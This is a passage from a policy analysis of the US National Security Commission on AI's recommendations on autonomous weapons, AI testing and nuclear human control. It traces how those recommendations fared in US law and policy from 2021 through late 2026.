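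So it matters whether a country gains by being the only one to automate. It may gain very little from automating nuclear launches if it is sure it could retaliate after a first strike. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar point that week on a panel, which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published as *Transcript from Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). He thought American generals were wary of AI in critical nuclear systems partly because they trusted the country's ability to strike back. A government without that trust might be less wary, and the commission cited public reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launches.

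With conventional weapons, being faster than the enemy may bring a real advantage. The commissioners did not state this reason, but it would be a good one for accepting an unverified promise about nuclear launches and not about autonomous weapons in general. Horowitz's example of a useful agreement without verification was a ban, the Biological Weapons Convention. He thought the lack of verification had probably made violations more likely, but that the norm against biological weapons was still important. He and the moderator, Paul Scharre, had been consultants to the commission.

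### The January 2021 debate

The commission discussed a draft of the report in public on January 25 and 26, 2021. Robert Work, the vice chair, expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes than people, and so cause fewer casualties and fewer skirmishes over misidentified targets. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," he said (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, Reuters).

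The same report mentions a warning from "a member from Microsoft" about pressure to build machines that react quickly, which could escalate conflicts. This was almost certainly Horvitz, the only commissioner from Microsoft. Dastin and Dave paraphrased the remark, so it is unclear how strongly he put it. He was probably not dissenting, because the draft already contained a similar warning. In the final text, that warning comes under the third judgment: competition could push states to field untested systems and favor designs that react faster and leave less time for human oversight.

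Work and Horvitz could both be right, because Work was talking about mistakes in individual engagements and Horvitz about how each side's weapons affect the other side's behavior. If a weapon halves the civilian deaths in each engagement but faster fighting doubles the number of engagements, total civilian deaths stay the same. Horvitz's warning is a reason not to field a weapon solely because it has a low error rate in tests, but it isn't a reason to avoid researching Work's claim, which Work himself called a hypothesis.

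### Civilian harm, arms races and escalation

The main humanitarian objection to autonomous weapons is that they are unpredictable. *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks*, published by Just Security later in March 2021, set out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross. It argued that the user of such a weapon does not choose a specific target, and so does not know exactly where or when the weapon will strike, or whom it will hit. But international humanitarian law requires people to judge each attack in its context. If the weapon also learns what to target, even its developers may be unable to predict or explain what it does.

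The commission's answer was careful design and testing, with more human control in places like cities. Just Security credited it for the added human control. But the commission left the details to each country. The ICRC wanted strict limits on which autonomous weapons are allowed and where, and it wanted people to be able to supervise them and switch them off. The Just Security article also reversed Work's phrase, suggesting a moral imperative to exclude autonomous weapons that target people directly. In May 2021 the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, called for new international rules, according to Defense One's *Red Cross Calls for More Limits on Autonomous Weapons* (2021). The commission considered only war, but Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) warned that police are also expected to use such weapons.

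Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, told Reuters that the commission's focus on competing with China and Russia "only serves to encourage arms races". The commission in effect replied that America's rivals were already building these weapons and that a treaty would not stop them. This is a reason not to stop alone, but it does not show that American programs have no effect on Russian and Chinese ones. The commission itself assumed such an effect when it argued for the nuclear pledge, since it expected that reassuring rivals about American plans would make them less inclined to automate.

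The commission gave its critics much of what they wanted on escalation. According to *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021), the Arms Control Association arranged a meeting between arms control experts and commission representatives in November 2020. The experts feared that if commanders on both sides relied on AI in battle, events could move too fast for humans to understand and lead to the early, unintended use of nuclear weapons. They proposed human control over all decisions on nuclear weapons, tripwires, and talks with Russia and China, and the commission took up all three in some form. Tripwires may be the weakest of these, because a commander who suspects that the enemy has switched off its tripwires has a reason to do the same.

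### Existing procedures and a new kind of testing

The second judgment is hard to reconcile with chapter 7, where the commission said that AI needs a new kind of TEVV because the old methods cannot supply enough evidence. The commissioners knew the two were connected, since in chapter 4 they referred readers to chapter 7 for how the United States should adapt its testing so that it "retains justified confidence" in AI systems. But "retains" implies that the United States already had that confidence.

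On the CNAS panel, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interpreted the report in a way that makes the two chapters compatible. She took the commission to mean that existing checks would stop a weapon that could not comply with IHL, not that compliant weapons were about to arrive. Horowitz said people's reactions depend on whether they trust the department to hold back what it cannot test. He trusted it to do so, partly because the military had not deployed much that people would consider unsafe.

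This is a fair defense, but the officials who approve weapons still depend on test results. If the tests cannot distinguish safe weapons from unsafe ones, officials can either refuse them all, which gives up the benefits Work hoped for, or approve some on weak evidence. The commission's own warning about competition suggests they would be under pressure to approve. Scharre thought the message from senior defense leaders, which the report partly reflected, was to go faster and work out the testing later. The second judgment is therefore plausible if it means that the department has the authority to stop a bad weapon, but chapter 7 gives good reason to doubt that the department could always recognize one.

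In April 2021, CNAS (2021) published a paper by Work, the vice chair, that proposed seven principles to complement Directive 3000.09. The principles were meant in part to make unintended attacks and loss of control less likely. His proposal does not contradict the second judgment, since good procedures can still be improved, but it suggests that he thought the existing rules left something out.

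## What US policy took up, 2021 to December 2026

The clearest trace of Horvitz's commission work in American law is a clause in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the fiscal 2023 defense authorization act that President Biden signed in December 2022. The clause requires the White House budget office (OMB) to consider the April 2021 version of the Key Considerations when it writes rules on how federal agencies use AI. Most other links between the commission and later policy are less direct. Agencies took many steps that resemble its advice, often for their own reasons, and the Trump administration has reversed some of them since 2025.

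### Responsible AI

OMB issued its rules in March 2024 and replaced them in April 2025 with memorandum M-25-21. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before they deploy it, monitor it afterward, make sure people can intervene, and offer appeals to the people it affects. The Key Considerations include all of these practices. But the law only requires OMB to consider them along with other material, such as the principles in a 2020 executive order, so it is hard to say which rules came from the commission. The rules also exclude national security systems, which were the commission's main subject.

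Biden dealt with national security systems separately, in a memorandum of October 2024 (NSM-25). The accompanying framework banned some uses of AI, set minimum testing and review practices for high-impact ones, and required national security agencies to appoint chief AI officers. These requirements came close to the senior leads and high-risk reviews the commission wanted, although chief AI officers must also promote AI, which may conflict with overseeing its risks.

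Little of this is left. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum. On June 5, 2026, he replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinds "associated guidance", presumably including the framework. NSPM-11 still calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties. It does not mention responsible-AI leads, appeals or special reviews of high-risk systems. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed NSPM-11's language on constitutional rights as lip service.

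Some of the lost safeguards could return. Trump gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days to write a new policy for these systems that follows M-25-21 as far as they think appropriate. If they copy that memo's testing and appeals requirements, practices from the Key Considerations will reach national security agencies indirectly.

The Defense Department has changed direction too. In May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered work on responsible AI, including a testing framework with real-time monitoring, and the department followed with a strategy in June 2022. The order and the strategy both resemble chapter 7 of the commission's report, but the department had adopted its own AI principles before the commission finished its guidelines. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" force, according to NOTUS's *The U.S.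 Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. In his memo, he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The commission also wanted speed but argued that the military would not use systems it could not trust. In their *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), four commissioners warned that if AI systems routinely failed, operators would not use them and Congress would not fund them.

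### Testing

In the same testimony, the commissioners thanked Congress for adopting a number of their recommendations in the fiscal 2021 defense act. That act also ordered NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The act became law on January 1, 2021, two months before the commission's final report, so any influence the commission had on it must have come from earlier advice. NIST was already working on standards by then. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, from March 2022, describes progress on a standards plan that NIST had published in August 2019 under an executive order from that February.

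NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It gives agencies a common vocabulary for trustworthiness, which the commission had said they lacked, but its use is voluntary. NIST had asked agencies about AI standards, and nearly all said AI was relevant to their work, but they took little direct part in setting standards, in some cases because they lacked the resources.

In November 2023 the Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to evaluate advanced models, which went beyond the standards and tools the commission had requested. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 but kept its job of evaluating models.

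The best evidence that the commission influenced thinking about military testing comes from another advisory body, the National Academies. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), which Air Force leaders had requested, quotes the commission's call for an entirely new type of testing. The National Academies committee wrote that it "echoes" the recommendation for continuous testing and monitoring. The committee also used the term "justified confidence" and wanted the Air Force to measure both that confidence and users' trust from design until after fielding.

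Two years after the commission's report, the Air Force had barely begun to build the new kind of testing that AI requires, though it was one of the services most likely to need it. The National Academies found that it had no service-wide policy for testing AI and relied on improvised methods, which worked for individual prototypes but would not scale. The usual split between tests during development and tests under operational conditions also breaks down when a system keeps learning after it is fielded. The committee wanted a general or a senior civilian to have authority over AI testing across the service. The existing chief of AI test and operations lacked the authority to make changes on that scale.

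The Defense Department later issued practical guidance, with a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024 and a guidebook on testing them during development in February 2025. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The manual is of limited use if too few people are left to check whether the services follow it. The cut also runs against the commission's advice to test continuously, which takes more work than a single round before fielding.

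Congress has continued to ask for standards. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act. One requires a standard way to assess the AI models the Defense Department already uses, and another sets up a committee of senior officials to make policy on the risks of advanced AI. NSPM-11 then gave the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence until October 3, 2026 to submit standard TEVV methods for review. Those methods may stay classified, so outsiders may never learn whether they meet the commission's standard.

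### The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09

The department reissued its policy on autonomous weapons in January 2023. One link to the commission is Michael Horowitz, a former commission consultant whom the department put in charge of the update in 2022. But the department gave other reasons for the change. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, cited advances in technology, a reorganized department and a different security environment, and wrote that the core of the policy was unchanged. That is consistent with the commission's view that the existing procedures were adequate, but it is also what one would expect if the commission's report had no influence.

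*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which AGORA reproduces, still requires two rounds of senior approval for autonomous weapons. The new version also created a working group to support the reviews. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Defense Department was serious about having a process, but considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

It is not clear whether the process has ever been used. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". After the revision, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department had left questions about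 the reviews unanswered for months. This weakens the commission's judgment that the department's procedures could ensure safe weapons, because the most important procedure was still untried less than two years before the final report.

### The 2026 rewrite

NSPM-11 required an updated directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* called this the first fixed revision cycle for the policy, although in 2021 the department was already supposed to review it annually. It is unclear whether the department met the September deadline.

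Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, worried that 90 days was too short. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, so that a host country would withdraw American access to its bases. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked whether the department's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. Horowitz, who was less concerned, told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, much as he had said in 2021, but he thought Congress could usefully put human judgment over the use of force into law.

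A department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This overstates what the directive requires, because a commander can exercise "appropriate" judgment by authorizing an attack in advance. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had corrected an Army colonel who said much the same in 2021.

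Early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. NOTUS links the strike to wider scrutiny of AI systems that help identify targets, but does not establish that AI caused the error. A human who approves a strike using an old database will make the same mistake as a machine, which is why the Key Considerations recommend that agencies track where their data comes from. Directive 3000.09 mainly covers weapons, so a program that only recommends targets can fall largely outside it.

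Meanwhile, the department is expanding its use of autonomous systems. Hegseth announced a new command for them on September 30 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Congress may add limits on the military's use of AI. The Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill doesn't define that phrase, which comes from the directive and is its vaguest. It would also put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents to Congress. The House Armed Services Committee's version includes a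 program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, similar to the bug bounty that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute wanted in 2021. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's text, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

### Companies' limits on military use

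The commission's guidelines covered systems bought from companies, but not what should happen if a company set stricter limits than the government. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using them for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic went to court.

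NSPM-11 addresses part of this dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year.

The rule on changes is good for testing, because if a vendor can quietly update a model, the military's test results may no longer apply to the model it is using. The rule on preventing use is harder to assess. It clearly covers a remote off switch, but it might also cover a contract term that forbids certain uses, which would leave only the limits the government sets for itself. Even a limit both sides accepted would depend on its wording, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't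 Need an Overhaul*, points out that people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### Nuclear weapons and diplomacy

The government did almost exactly what the commission asked on nuclear weapons. The October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the President's decisions on starting or ending nuclear use. But the commission had described its proposal as affirming existing policy, so officials might have made this commitment anyway.

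In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commission had sought such a commitment from both China and Russia, but Russia has not made a similar agreement with the United States. A month later Congress wrote into the fiscal 2025 defense act the related principle that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a President's nuclear orders. The October 2024 framework had also banned removing humans from nuclear decisions. That framework is no longer in force and NSPM-11 contains no such ban, but the statute still applies.

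In February 2023, the State Department launched a political declaration on military AI that roughly corresponds to the commission's plan for shared standards. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It covers legal reviews, testing, training, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It is not binding, and the final text omits an earlier line on human control of nuclear weapons.

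The United States has continued to oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons. It voted for a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but, like Russia, voted against one in November 2025. The commission would have agreed with opposing a ban, but it also wanted the United States to lead on reducing the risks, and voting against further UN work makes that harder.

### Horvitz after the commission

Biden appointed Horvitz to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in 2021. In May 2022, Horvitz testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee about AI and cybersecurity. He described how attackers could use AI and how they could attack AI systems themselves, a danger the Key Considerations had covered under data poisoning and model inversion.

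He also put red teaming into practice. In a paper in *Science* in October 2025, he and his colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA suppliers' order-screening software often missed them. They told the suppliers before publishing and helped them fix the software. The improved versions caught, on average, about 97 percent of the sequences most likely to work.

Horvitz made his most pointed comments on regulation in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. He told an audience of researchers that having no regulation would "hold us back", and that guidance, regulation and reliability controls could help the field advance faster. The press reported at the time that Microsoft was among the companies lobbying for the ban, so he was apparently at odds with his employer. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from its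 bill.

His argument resembles the one for justified confidence, that people adopt a technology sooner if they have good reason to trust it. But he now applied it to binding rules, as he had in the COVID-19 paper, and not only to practices agencies could adapt for themselves.

### The recommendations in late 2026

| Recommendation | Main action | Evidence of influence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
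| Agencies adopt the Key Considerations | OMB rules, 2024 and 2025 | Strong: a 2022 law names them | In force outside national security systems |
| NIST provides standards and metrics | Risk framework, 2023 | Possible, through the commission's 2020 advice | Voluntary |
| New TEVV for military AI | Test manual and guidebook, 2024–25 | National Academies cite the commission; the guidance resembles its advice | Test office halved; new methods due October 2026 |
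| Senior leads and high-risk reviews | National security memorandum, 2024 | Resemblance | Rescinded; replacement policy due September 2026 |
| Rely on Directive 3000.09 | Revised 2023 | Weak: a former consultant led the revision | Rewrite ordered June 2026; outcome unclear |
| Humans authorize nuclear use | Posture review, 2022; US-China statement and defense act, 2024 | Close match, but already US policy | Statute in force; no Russian commitment |
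| Shared standards for autonomous weapons | Political declaration, 2023 | Resemblance | Not binding; China and Russia outside |
| No global ban | Vote against UN resolution, 2025 | Position predates the commission | Unchanged |
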